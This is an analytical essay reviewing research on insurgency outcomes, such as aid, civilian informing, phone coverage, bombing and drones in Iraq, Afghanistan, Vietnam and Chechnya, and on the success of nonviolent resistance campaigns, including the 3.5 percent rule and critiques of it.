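This theory helps explain why powerful armies can beat other armies quickly and then lose to insurgents in the same country. It is less useful for predicting which counterinsurgencies will fail, because almost all of them need some cooperation from the population. Aims can also change during a war. A government that is losing may settle for less, and one that wins easily may adopt a harder aim, so researchers have to record the original aim rather than one already shaped by how the war went.

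### Partial democracies

RAND's *How Insurgencies End* reports that partial democracies did especially badly, winning about one decided war for every seven they lost. Fearon and Laitin found that these mixed regimes were also more prone to civil war, and suspected that internal divisions were the reason. Those divisions might also explain the defeats.

The ratio depends on few wars. RAND's study includes only 26 insurgent victories, so the 1-to-7 ratio comes from at most about 30 decided wars and possibly as few as eight. If governments won one war in eight, the 95 percent interval for their win rate would run from about 2 to 47 percent. The upper end is close to the 52 percent of decided wars that governments won across the whole study.

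Classification is also a problem. Rhodesia and apartheid South Africa held competitive elections for a white minority and repressed everyone else. If they count as partial democracies, their defeats may be due more to minority rule than to mixed institutions. Fighting can also push a country into the mixed category, as Fearon and Laitin warned, and Getmansky cites work by James Vreeland that supports this.

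### Do casualties lead to withdrawal?

Surveys suggest that public support for a war depends on more than the number of casualties. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler, in *Success Matters* (2005), found that Americans who expected to win in Iraq were more willing to accept further deaths. On this view, Tet damaged support for the Vietnam War partly because it made victory seem less likely. But supporting a war may also lead people to expect victory, since they have a reason to believe it is going well.

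Insurgents may respond to signs that the stronger country's support for a war is weakening. Radha Iyengar and Jonathan Monten (2008) found that attacks in Iraq rose after periods when the war drew more public criticism in the United States, especially in areas with better access to international news. This fits Mack's view that insurgents fight partly to influence politics in the stronger country. The increases were modest, though, and insurgents may have moved attacks they had already planned to a more useful time.

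Evidence on NATO countries in Afghanistan suggests that public opinion affected troop numbers but didn't decide whether a country stayed. Sarah Kreps (2010) found that most governments kept or increased their forces even though their publics opposed the war. She attributes this to agreement among the main political parties, which left voters no clear way to punish anyone for the war. In the Netherlands, where the governing parties disagreed about extending the mission, the government fell in February 2010 and Dutch troops began to leave that August. Nikolay Marinov, William Nomikos and Josh Robbins (2015) found that governments committed fewer troops as elections approached. Election dates usually have little to do with events in Afghanistan, so this is better evidence that public opinion affected troop numbers than a comparison of popular and unpopular wars would be.

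American deaths in Afghanistan peaked at about 500 in 2010, when the United States was increasing its forces. From 2015 to 2020 fewer than 30 American service members died there each year, yet the United States agreed in 2020 to withdraw and left in 2021. A sudden reaction to casualties can't explain that decision. Sensitivity to casualties may have mattered earlier, when the United States cut its force from about 100,000 to roughly 10,000 and left most of the ground fighting to Afghan soldiers, who died in far greater numbers.

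## What do local data show about civilians, information and air power?

Although each war has only one outcome, researchers can compare thousands of attacks, aid projects and air strikes across districts within it. Such data from Iraq suggest that insurgents attack less where civilians can and will inform on them. The evidence on air and artillery strikes is mixed. Bombing strengthened the insurgents in South Vietnam, while shelling in Chechnya and drone strikes in Pakistan seem to have reduced attacks. All these studies measure local violence, usually over weeks or months, so they provide little evidence about who wins.

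### Why would civilians inform?

Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, model insurgency as a contest among a government, a rebel group and the local community. They assume that the government can stop any attack it knows about, so an attack's success depends largely on whether someone reports it. They adapted the model from one of street gangs, which also need their neighbors to keep quiet.

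The government and the rebels move first. The government decides how much to spend on services, such as clean water and policing, and how much effort to put into patrols and raids. The rebels decide how much violence to use against the government. The community sees what both have done and then chooses whether to share information anonymously.

The government's chance of controlling the area is the share of the community's information that civilians pass on, multiplied by the army's ability to act on it. Both factors run from 0 to 1, so the government has no chance of control if civilians share nothing, however strong the army is, or if the army can't act on what they share.

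The community informs on the rebels if it would be better off under the government. Government control brings services of value *g*, but the community dislikes that control to the extent that it sympathizes with the rebels, *n*. Under rebel control, it gets no services and continues to suffer rebel violence at level *v*. It therefore informs if *n* < *g* + *v*.

Suppose *n* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and neither side knows its value. If services are worth 3 and violence is 2, the community informs whenever *n* is below 5, which is half the time. An army with an ability of 0.8 then has a 40 percent chance of control. If the government raises services to 5 and the rebels don't react, the chance of informing rises to 70 percent and the chance of control to 56 percent.

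But the rebels do react. Their attacks succeed only where the government lacks control, so better services make violence less rewarding. Suppose violence at level *v* brings the rebels a benefit of *v* if it succeeds and a burden of 0.11 times *v* squared whether or not it succeeds. Their best level of violence then falls from 2 to about 1.6.

The model therefore predicts that aid reduces attacks, especially if it pays for things people want. It also predicts that people will share less information after the government harms civilians and more after the rebels do.

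The prediction about aid holds only if people lose at least some services when the rebels take over. People have no reason to inform on rebels to protect a clinic that will stay open whoever is in charge. In Afghanistan, 61 percent of 210 officers and officials who ran aid projects said they would halt one if local people increased their support for the insurgents.

### Did aid reduce attacks in Iraq?

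Berman and colleagues tested the model on a program that gave American commanders in Iraq money for small local projects. Together with two similar but much smaller programs, it paid for 29,975 projects costing about $3.1 billion. The researchers compared this spending with attacks on Coalition and Iraqi forces in each of Iraq's 104 districts, every half-year from 2004 to 2008.

Districts that received more money had more attacks, presumably because commanders spent most where they expected trouble. To reduce this selection effect, Berman and colleagues tested whether attacks in a district fell when spending there rose, allowing for the district's existing trend. The table shows the change in attacks per 100,000 people over half a year for each extra dollar spent per person. The intervals come from the published standard errors.

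| Type of spending | Change in attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All local projects, 2004–2006 | +0.4 | −0.1 to +0.9 |
| All local projects, 2007–2008 | −1.6 | −2.7 to −0.5 |
| Projects of $50,000 or less, 2004–2008 | −5.3 | −8.4 to −2.3 |
| Projects over $50,000, 2004–2008 | −0.8 | −1.6 to −0.03 |

Over the whole period, the average Iraqi lived in a district with about 59 attacks per 100,000 people every half year and about $10.60 of local project spending per person. At the 2007–2008 rate, that much spending would prevent about 17 attacks per 100,000 people.

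Small projects seem to have done the most good per dollar, though they were only about an eighth of the spending. Larger projects needed more approvals from distant officials, so commanders may have chosen the small ones with better knowledge of what people wanted. Other American reconstruction programs spent more than six times as much per person and did not reduce attacks.

The improvement after 2006 is harder to credit to aid, because much else changed at the same time. The United States sent more troops, moved soldiers in Baghdad from large bases to more than 60 small outposts, and had them patrol more on foot. Berman and colleagues think this helped commanders learn what people needed, which would make aid more effective. But these changes could also have reduced attacks directly in the places that received the money. The researchers had no data on troop numbers, so they used spending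 on large projects, which needed more soldiers to guard them, as a rough substitute. The estimate for small projects barely changed, which makes it less likely that the troop changes explain the result but doesn't rule it out.

### Aid can also attract attacks

In the Philippines, an aid program seems to have had the opposite effect. *Aid Under Fire* (2014), by Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston, studied a program open only to municipalities below a poverty cutoff. It compared places just poor enough to qualify with places that narrowly missed out. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so a difference in violence between them probably comes from the program.

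The municipalities that qualified suffered many more casualties, mostly because insurgents attacked while officials were still preparing the projects. Crost and his coauthors think the insurgents wanted to stop the program before it could weaken their support. If so, the insurgents shared the model's assumption that aid can win people over. But they could try to keep the aid from arriving, a possibility the model leaves out.

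Iraq may therefore be the more unusual case. Christoph Zürcher's 2017 review of 19 studies concluded that aid in conflict zones was more likely to increase violence than to reduce it. When aid did reduce violence, it was usually in areas that were already fairly secure.

### Do civilian deaths lead to more attacks?

In *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro (2012) tested the prediction about civilian harm with weekly data on the same 104 Iraqi districts, from February 2004 to February 2009. They counted civilians killed by Coalition forces and civilians killed by insurgents during attacks on Coalition or government targets. They left out sectarian murders, which had different causes.

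Heavy fighting causes both civilian deaths and further attacks, so a simple comparison of the two would mislead. Condra and Shapiro instead rely on chance in who dies. Whether a stray bullet hits a person or a wall can depend on where someone happened to be standing. The number of attacks in a district had a correlation of 0.95 from one week to the next. For deaths caused by the Coalition, the correlation was only 0.04, which suggests that chance played a large part.

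They ran a regression on 26,416 district-weeks, relating the change in attacks to the previous week's change in deaths. They also matched district-weeks with similar recent histories of violence and compared what happened next.

In the matched data, each civilian killed by the Coalition led to about 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 people the following week (interval 0.08 to 0.24). A typical incident killed two civilians, which means about 0.9 extra attacks in a district of average size. The increase lasted two to five weeks.

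The regression estimate was also positive, but only 0.0027 attacks per 100,000 people for each death, about a sixtieth as large. Condra and Shapiro point out that the two methods use different samples, because matching drops many district-weeks. Even so, a gap this wide leaves the size of the effect much less certain than its direction.

For civilians killed by insurgents, the methods agree more closely. Each death led to about 0.02 fewer attacks per 100,000 people the following week, though the interval from the matched data includes no effect. An average incident of this kind would prevent about 0.4 attacks in a mixed district of typical size. (The article says 3.6, but its own estimates imply the smaller figure.)

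The types of attack give some evidence for the information explanation over the possibility that Iraqis could have joined the insurgents out of anger or a wish for revenge. After Coalition forces killed civilians, shootings and roadside bombings increased, but rocket and mortar attacks fell. Anger alone should have increased all of these attacks. Neighbors are more likely to see insurgents planting a bomb than firing rockets from far away.

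In Afghanistan, Shapiro and other researchers estimated that avoiding two incidents with civilian casualties prevented one attack in an average district over the next six weeks, RFE/RL reported.

### How many more people call in tips?

Until recently, nobody outside government could check whether civilian deaths changed the flow of information, because records of tips were secret. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro 2021) uses weekly counts of tips from 13 Iraqi provinces over 60 weeks in 2007 and 2008. Each civilian killed by insurgents led to about 0.2 more tips in the province. Each one killed by Coalition forces led to about 0.64 fewer, but this result was statistically significant only with weighted data.

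These effects are small. Insurgents killed four civilians in a typical week when they killed any, which would produce about one extra tip, or 5 percent of the weekly average. But one tip can matter if it leads soldiers to a bomb factory or a senior commander. One American counterintelligence unit credited the tip program with 80 percent of its human sources.

The estimates also changed before publication. In their 2016 draft, Shaver and Shapiro reported about 0.5 extra tips for each civilian killed by insurgents, more than twice the published figure, and about 0.8 fewer tips for each civilian killed by the Coalition.

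According to the draft, insurgents looked for informers by stopping people at improvised checkpoints and checking the call records on their phones. Anyone they identified as an informer could expect torture and death. The tip lines received more than 5,000 calls a day, but three in four were harassment or death threats, apparently meant to tie up the operators.

Because of this danger, civilians can punish the government's mistakes more easily than the insurgents'. Someone angry with the government can stay silent, which is safe and is what most people do anyway, but someone angry with the insurgents has to risk death to inform on them.

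### Do people blame both sides equally?

People may also judge the two sides by different standards. In *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013), Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai surveyed men in Pashtun areas of Afghanistan. Asking directly about support for the Taliban or for ISAF, the NATO-led force, would have been dangerous and unreliable, so interviewers asked about policies such as prison reform and told a randomly chosen part of the sample that one side endorsed them. If an endorsement makes a policy more popular, people probably support the side that gave it.

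Men who reported harm from ISAF supported it less and supported the Taliban more, but men who reported harm from the Taliban did not support ISAF more. The authors suggest that people excuse harm by their own group more readily than harm by outsiders. The Iraqi data partly fit this explanation, since Condra and Shapiro found no clear reaction against insurgents in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular.

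In the model, people respond to what each side has done, so they need to know who did what. That can be difficult when both sides spread false stories. Daniel Silverman's *Seeing Is Disbelieving* (2024) argues that people who live near the fighting are better at spotting false stories than people farther away, because their safety depends on it. If so, a bombing may affect opinion differently in the village it hit than in the rest of the country, and a local study would measure only the effect in the village.

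### Phones make informing safer

If fear keeps people from informing, giving them a safer way to do it should reduce violence even if nobody's loyalties change. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, tested this with data on when an Iraqi phone company switched on its towers between 2004 and 2009. Phones let people inform privately, without meeting anyone, but they also help insurgents coordinate and set off bombs.

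After a tower brought coverage to an area for the first time, insurgent violence there fell by about 40 percent of its average level. Towers that only added capacity to an existing network had no such effect. If the company had just been building in places that were already becoming safer, violence should have fallen around both kinds of tower, so that explanation is less likely. A tower cost between $50,000 and $200,000, which was very little by the standards of the war.

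Iraqi insurgents don't seem to have expected this. They attacked water and electricity supplies but spared the phone network, and they threatened companies that were slow to build towers. The Taliban ordered companies to switch their towers off at night. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, attribute the difference to the competing effects of phones, which help insurgents organize but also help people inform on them.

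The Taliban may have judged better. Gonzalez (2020), in *Cell Phone Access and Insurgent Violence*, divided Afghanistan into squares one kilometer wide, calculated the signal strength in each, and compared squares that barely had coverage with squares that barely missed it, often because a small hill blocked the signal. In another version of the study, *Mobile phone access and insurgent violence*, Gonzalez reports that coverage lowered the chance of an attack by 2 percentage points. The effect was larger near towns and main roads and in the morning, when more people could see insurgents at work. Bombs also failed more often in those places.

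A 2013 study by Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach linked new phone coverage in Africa to slightly more conflict. Shapiro and Weidmann suggest that many African governments can't act on the tips they receive, which would fit the model. They also point out that journalists hear about more violence where people have phones, so some of the increase may come from more reporting rather than more violence.

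### Does security have to come first?

Some researchers think the information model gets the order of events wrong. They think people cooperate with a government only after it has shown it can win. Jacqueline Hazelton argues in *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021) that governments defeat insurgencies through force and deals with elites, with little help from reform or popular support. In her account, the government gives militia leaders, local strongmen or political rivals a share of power or money in return for fighters and information. It then uses force to cut insurgents off from civilians, often by controlling or moving the civilians.

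Hazelton bases this on campaigns including those in Malaya, Greece, Oman and El Salvador. They show that governments have won without treating civilians well. But most of her cases are government successes, so they can't show how often the same methods fail.

Lee makes a related argument in *Counterinsurgency Myths & Methods* about Tall Afar, the Iraqi city that American officials held up in 2005 as a model of winning over the population. The company previously responsible for the city could no longer enter it without heavy losses. Its replacement, the 3rd Armored Cavalry Regiment, spent the summer driving tanks through the streets to locate insurgents. It built a 12-mile earth wall around the city and gathered about 8,000 soldiers. The main assault began in September with 40 bombing raids in one night. In the first three days, troops killed more than 150 insurgents and detained over 600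 people.

The regiment set up 26 outposts in the city only afterward. Reconstruction began in October, and police recruiting began in earnest in November. Reliable information from residents became much easier to get once the insurgents had lost control. Lee concludes that aid and engagement with tribal leaders did not themselves reduce violence and could help only after force had reduced it.

Tall Afar is strong evidence against the idea that a government can gain control of an insurgent-held city by spending money. It is weaker evidence against the model, because in the model aid and tips achieve nothing without military effort. The outposts gave the Americans both more control and more contact with residents, so this case alone can't show which kept the insurgents from returning.

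### Can force from a distance replace informants?

Most of the evidence from Iraq concerns soldiers on the ground. According to Van Wie, ground forces caused 62 percent of the incidents in which Coalition forces killed or injured civilians. An incumbent that relied on aircraft or artillery would have fewer soldiers for civilians to talk to, and might hope not to need civilians' help.

Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín tested the effects of bombing in Vietnam in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018). The American military regularly assessed the security of South Vietnamese hamlets. A computer combined the answers to many questions into a score, then rounded it to one of five grades. Planners saw only the grade and bombed hamlets with worse grades more often.

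Two hamlets scoring 2.49 and 2.51 would be almost equally secure, but the computer would round the first to 2 and the second to 3, so one would be bombed more than the other only because of rounding. Dell and Querubín compared hamlets on either side of these rounding thresholds, which let them separate the effects of bombing from the conditions that usually led to it.

They found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity, weakened local government and made people less active in noncommunist organizations. Along the boundary between two military regions, insurgents also seem to have attacked more on the side where the US Army relied on heavy firepower than on the side where the Marines worked more closely with villagers.

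In Chechnya, Lyall's *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) found the opposite. Russian forces often shelled villages with little regard for whether insurgents were there. Lyall matched shelled villages with similar unshelled ones and found that attacks from the shelled villages fell by about a quarter relative to the others. Villages that suffered more deaths or damage did not produce more attacks afterward. Condra and Shapiro accept this as evidence that indiscriminate violence can sometimes suppress insurgents.

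The two results may differ because the studies measured different things. Lyall counted attacks over a short period, while Dell and Querubín also looked at whether people cooperated with the government. Villagers who wanted the shelling to stop might have asked the insurgents to leave without becoming any more loyal to Russia. Russia also had soldiers and allied Chechen militias on the ground, so shelling was not a substitute for local forces. Lyall's comparison also depends on how well he matched the villages, whereas the rounding thresholds in Vietnam come closer to a random experiment.

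Drones can strike more selectively than artillery and watch an area for hours. Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi, in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016), found that strikes between 2007 and 2011 were associated with fewer and less deadly militant attacks, and with militants killing fewer tribal elders. The data couldn't show whether the strikes helped the militants recruit.

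Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore, in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (2019), studied the American drone program as a whole instead of individual strikes. In the year before it began, the affected area of Pakistan had about 21 insurgent attacks a month. The program reduced this by 9 to 13 a month, more than the damage from the strikes could explain. Insurgents who feared being tracked moved around less, avoided their phones and began to suspect each other of spying.

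This is the best evidence here that surveillance from a distance can suppress an insurgency. But the suspicion of spies suggests that informants still mattered, and Pakistan's government also helped the United States.

The hunt for Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, shows how hard it is to separate the effects of civilian tips and phone intercepts. Good Authority's *Will cell phones help insurgents or the regimes they oppose* says that phone intercepts were key to finding him. Shaver and Shapiro's draft cites a report that tips from civilians led to the bombing that killed him. Both may be true. Shapiro and Weidmann's 40 percent figure has the same problem, because a new tower lets people call in tips and also lets the government listen to insurgents.

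In Tall Afar, surveillance equipment couldn't make up for poor human sources. Lee reports that the equipment gave the regiment an incomplete picture, so the soldiers went into the streets and drew fire to find the insurgents.

### Why a quiet district may not be under control

Fewer attacks could mean that either the government or the insurgents have driven the other side out. The Iraqi data mostly record attacks on Coalition and Iraqi forces, so a town that soldiers no longer enter may look peaceful. Governments also sometimes leave weak rebels alone in remote areas because fighting them isn't worth the trouble.

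Insurgents can also move or wait. The drop in violence around new phone towers in Iraq extended slightly beyond the towers' range, so the insurgents hadn't simply shifted their attacks to the next village, but they could have moved farther away or saved their weapons for later. Condra and Shapiro measured effects lasting a few weeks, and note that actions that increase attacks in the short term might still help end a war, for instance by leading to a settlement.

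Local comparisons also miss anything that affects every district equally. Suppose a corrupt government causes 20 extra attacks in every district, while a phone tower prevents 5 in one of them. Comparing districts would show the benefit of the tower but not the larger harm from corruption. For the same reason, local comparisons can miss the effects of foreign sponsors, divisions in the capital and an ally's decision to leave, any of which might decide the war.

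Local success against insurgents can be temporary, as it was in Iraq. Al-Qaeda in Iraq had lost Anbar province by 2008, but by 2015 its successor, the Islamic State, had captured the province's two largest cities, Fallujah and Ramadi. The Iraqi government set up new tip lines so that people there could report on the Islamic State.

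## How often does nonviolent resistance succeed, and why?

Civilians affect an insurgency largely through what they tell each side or hide from it, but in a nonviolent campaign they resist directly, through strikes, boycotts, mass demonstrations and refusals to obey. In the best-known data, nonviolent campaigns have achieved their aims about twice as often as armed ones since 1900. It is less clear how much of that gap is due to the method. Both kinds of campaign have succeeded much less often since 2010.

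### Comparing 323 campaigns

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist now at Harvard, first saw the project as a way to prove that violence worked better, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019). Maria Stephan worked for a center that promotes the study of nonviolent conflict.

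*Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by Stephan and Chenoweth with the same title as the book, defines a campaign as a continuing series of actions toward a political goal, with recognizable leaders, unlike a riot. Nearly all the campaigns in the data aimed to overthrow a government, expel a foreign occupier or win independence for a territory. The data exclude movements for social or economic reform, such as the American civil rights movement.

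The list's nonviolent and violent campaigns come from different kinds of sources. For the nonviolent campaigns, Stephan and Chenoweth searched the scholarly literature, checked each case against other sources and asked experts which campaigns were missing. They took most of the violent campaigns from an updated Correlates of War list, which includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Many of the violent campaigns were insurgencies, but some were conventional civil wars.

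The article counts a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. A campaign that won major concessions but not its full goal counts as a limited success. By these criteria, 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded fully, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. The book uses a time limit of one year from the campaign's peak.

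*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extended the list to 628 campaigns through 2019. Success rates among the 565 that had ended were similar to those in the earlier list.

| Result, 1900–2019 | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Gentler governments don't fully explain why nonviolent campaigns succeed more often. Among 234 campaigns that governments met with violence, the odds of full success rather than failure were 6.4 times as high for nonviolent campaigns as for armed ones, with other conditions held fixed. This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, although Stephan and Chenoweth describe the nonviolent campaigns as six times likelier to succeed. Ignoring limited successes, if an armed campaign had a 25 percent chance of success, a similar nonviolent one would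 have about a 68 percent chance, which is less than three times as high.

### How can people without weapons remove a ruler?

A ruler depends on other people to collect taxes, run the railways, staff the ministries and carry guns. Nonviolent campaigns try to get enough of those people to stop.

A campaign first has to attract participants, which is easier without weapons. An insurgent usually has to be fit, leave home, find a secret organization and be willing to kill, whereas someone who joins a boycott can go back to work the next day. Protest can be dangerous too, but a nonviolent campaign can offer less risky ways to take part, such as staying at home during a strike.

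These lower barriers bring in a wider range of people, including parents, older people and clerks. Some of their relatives, colleagues and customers work for the government or serve in its army. A police officer facing a large crowd may know people in it. The officer also has less to fear from changing sides, because an unarmed movement is less likely than insurgents to kill a defector.

People with such ties may then stop cooperating. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, many white business owners came to support the movement against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and international sanctions. When Hong Kong hospital workers went on strike in February 2020 to demand that the government close the border with mainland China, the government closed all but three checkpoints.

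If enough people refuse to obey, the ruler has too few people to carry out orders. Political scientists call it a loyalty shift when soldiers, police or officials disobey or change sides. Violence against unarmed people can speed up these shifts by turning more of the ruler's supporters against the government, an effect researchers call backfire.

The East Timorese used both armed and nonviolent resistance against Indonesia, which invaded in 1975. By 1980 the Indonesian army had destroyed most of the armed resistance, and close to a third of the population had died. The surviving guerrilla commander, Xanana Gusmão, rebuilt the movement around a broad coalition, and from 1988 its underground civilian wing led nonviolent protests. In 1991 Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people at a funeral procession. A British filmmaker recorded the massacre, and the film caused outrage abroad.

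Few Indonesian soldiers or officials had personal ties to the Timorese, so the movement set out to create ties with Indonesians. Timorese students at Indonesian universities learned the language, worked with human rights groups and organized joint protests against President Suharto's dictatorship. After Suharto fell in 1998, his successor allowed a referendum, in which almost 80 percent of voters chose independence. Indonesian-backed militias then devastated the territory, and an international force had to restore order.

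The case suggests that a movement can build ties it initially lacks, though foreign pressure and the fall of Suharto also helped. Stephan and Chenoweth accept that differences of language, religion or culture may weaken a movement's influence over its opponents. This problem could be worse if machines did the enforcing.

### Do numbers and loyalty shifts explain the results?

The evidence on participation fits the theory. Nonviolent campaigns in the original data attracted, on average, about four times as many people as violent ones, and 20 of the 25 largest were nonviolent. Larger campaigns were also more likely to succeed. But people may join a movement because it looks likely to win, so a campaign's size may partly reflect the ruler's weakness.

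The evidence on loyalty shifts is more mixed. Stephan and Chenoweth counted only large-scale breakdowns in obedience within the security forces, not individual desertions. When such a breakdown occurred, a nonviolent campaign's odds of full success rather than failure were 46 times as high as without one. The link is strong, but the exact figure is unreliable because it is based on only 94 campaigns. They found no statistically significant link for violent campaigns.

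Soldiers also have good reason to defect when they can see that a government is about to fall. Stephan and Chenoweth say they can't establish cause because their data don't record whether the defections came before or after the campaign was close to winning.

Stephan and Chenoweth also expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections from the security forces than violent ones, but their data didn't clearly confirm it. The odds of a major defection were about 1.5 times as high in nonviolent campaigns, with a 95 percent interval from 0.9 to 2.6. Defections occurred in 52 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of successful violent ones. Nearly half of the nonviolent campaigns that succeeded therefore did so without a major defection. Civil servants or business leaders may have withdrawn their support instead, as Stephan and Chenoweth think happened in many of the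 1989 revolutions in Europe, but their data don't cover defections by these groups.

Repression also didn't detectably backfire by raising nonviolent campaigns' chances of success, though they did much better than violent campaigns under repression. The massacre in East Timor may have helped the campaign there, but there may be as many cases where repression frightened people into staying at home.

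Foreign support seems to matter less for nonviolent movements than for insurgents. Open support from a foreign state nearly tripled the odds of success for violent campaigns but had no detectable effect on nonviolent ones. A nonviolent movement that depends on foreign money may neglect recruitment at home or look like a foreign tool. Insurgents need fewer active participants, so losing potential recruits in these ways hurts them less.

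### What does the 3.5 percent rule measure?

In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth reported that no campaign in the data had failed once 3.5 percent of the population took part in its peak event. The idea built on a 1995 book by the political scientist Mark Lichbach, who had suggested a threshold of 5 percent. In the United States, 3.5 percent would be about 12 million people.

The figure counts people at a single event, usually the largest demonstration, according to the Commons Library, an online library for activists. A movement that brought out the same 1 percent of the population ten times would still count as 1 percent. A large crowd could matter because it disrupts the economy, many more people probably sympathize than turn out, and officials may conclude that the movement will win.

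Chenoweth calls the 3.5% figure a description of past movements and a rule of thumb, and says that organization, momentum and leadership are probably as important as size (*Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, 2024). One activist, however, told Harvard Magazine that the figure had become "kind of a golden rule" (*The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy*, 2025).

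The rule also has exceptions in Bahrain and Brunei. Bahrain's movement of 2011 to 2014 failed even though more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak. Chenoweth points out that both countries are small monarchies whose rulers had powerful foreign allies.

Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 percent of the population. A summary by Harvard Kennedy School, where Chenoweth teaches, wrongly describes the 3.5 percent rule as the observation that most of them did.

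Few campaigns get this large, so even if 15 had passed the threshold and all had succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. The earlier movements also weren't trying to reach a particular size. Many drew huge crowds after long planning and organizing, and a movement that draws as many people for one day without that preparation may not have the same influence.

### Why have success rates fallen since 2010?

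Nonviolent campaigns have become more common and less successful. A record 96 began between 2010 and 2019, up from 60 in the previous decade.

| | 1980s | 1990s | 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | over 40% | 65% | under 34% |
| Average share of population at the peak | 2% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Nonviolent campaigns with a violent fringe | 30–35% | 30–35% | over 50% |

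Only 8 percent of violent campaigns succeeded between 2010 and 2019. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about four times as often in that decade, compared with twice as often over the whole period. The gap widened only because the success rate of violent campaigns fell even more than that of nonviolent ones.

Chenoweth considers several explanations that involve governments. Rulers have seen many others fall to mass protest, so they take it more seriously and have learned to infiltrate movements, divide them and provoke them into violence. Some surviving regimes, such as those in Iran, Belarus and Venezuela, have kept the loyalty of important supporters through repeated challenges. The United States has also put less pressure on its allies to respect human rights, though Chenoweth doubts it ever had much influence over them.

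Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves. They have become smaller and rely too heavily on street demonstrations, which are easy to organize but often less disruptive than a general strike. Movements can use social media to bring out a crowd within days, before they have the organization to plan, negotiate or keep going. Social media also helps governments identify dissidents and spread false information. More movements now tolerate a violent fringe, which gives the government an excuse for a crackdown and may put off potential supporters.

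These explanations are hard to separate because surveillance can make movements smaller, and government agents can create the violent fringe. The low success rate of armed campaigns suggests that governments have become harder to defeat by any method, since reliance on street protest can't explain why insurgents are losing. But armed campaigns began doing worse in the 1970s, well before nonviolent ones did, so the two declines may have partly different causes.

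Some of the fall in success rates may also come from better records. Chenoweth notes that the internet makes it easier to learn about events that once would have gone unreported. If researchers now find more of the failures, the earlier success rates were too high.

### Are failed nonviolent campaigns missing from the data?

Stephan and Chenoweth call this the major limitation of their study. A war that kills thousands usually enters the historical record whoever wins, but a protest movement that police break up in its first week may not.

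*Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) reports that another researcher, Lehoucq, found 13 campaigns in Latin America that he thought the list should have included. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth replied that some cases were missing, but that Lehoucq may have used different criteria.

Dworschak also reran the book's eight main regressions. In the three that cover all 323 campaigns, the odds of success were about three times as high for nonviolent campaigns as for violent ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In the most detailed regression, which covers only 134 campaigns, the odds were 1.5 times as high, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.8. This last result has a mark for high significance in the book's table, but according to a footnote, the mark refers to the combined effect of nonviolence and the number of participants.

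Those 134 campaigns are the ones with participation figures, which the detailed model needs because it controls for participation. Attracting more people is the main way nonviolence is supposed to help, so if that theory is right, its advantage should shrink when the model compares campaigns of equal size.

Dworschak found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign would, on average, overturn the book's main findings. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the most detailed result was already not statistically significant. The next most detailed was significant only by a loose standard, so one extra failure could easily make it insignificant too.

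Only a much larger number of missing cases would remove the gap in the raw success rates. In the original data, 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. To bring the nonviolent rate down to 26 percent, the data would have to be missing 104 nonviolent campaigns for every 100 it includes, and all of the missing ones would have to be failures. A more realistic guess is that it is missing one for every two it includes, and that the missing ones succeeded as rarely as Lehoucq's. The nonviolent success rate would then be about 44 percent.

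The data also leave out some failed armed campaigns, because the 1,000-death threshold excludes uprisings that ended early. Nobody knows which kind of failure is missing more often, so the raw gap in success rates probably isn't just a result of missing cases, but its size is uncertain.

### What if protesters throw stones?

Stephan and Chenoweth classified each campaign by its main method, so a movement can count as nonviolent even if some of its members rioted. About 40 percent of the nonviolent campaigns in Chenoweth's longer list had a violent fringe.

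*Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (Anisin 2020) argues that this gives nonviolence credit for what riots achieved. Anisin divided campaigns into four groups: nonviolent, unarmed violent (such as rioting or throwing stones), reactive violent (fighting back against government violence) and fully violent. He also added campaigns he thought the original study had missed, including some from the nineteenth century. In his data, nonviolent campaigns succeeded 48 percent of the time, and those with unarmed or reactive violence succeeded more often.

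Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, reply that Anisin doesn't explain how much violence it takes to move a campaign out of the nonviolent group. He classifies Madagascar's campaign of 1991 to 1993 as unarmed violent, but news reports mention stone-throwing in only 2 percent of its 147 events. Large movements are also more likely to win, to include some rioters, and to attract reporters who notice the rioters. Campaigns with riots could therefore succeed more often even if the riots didn't help.

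In later work, Chenoweth partly accepts Anisin's point. Organized armed violence seems to reduce an otherwise nonviolent movement's chances of success, but the effect of unarmed violence is less clear.

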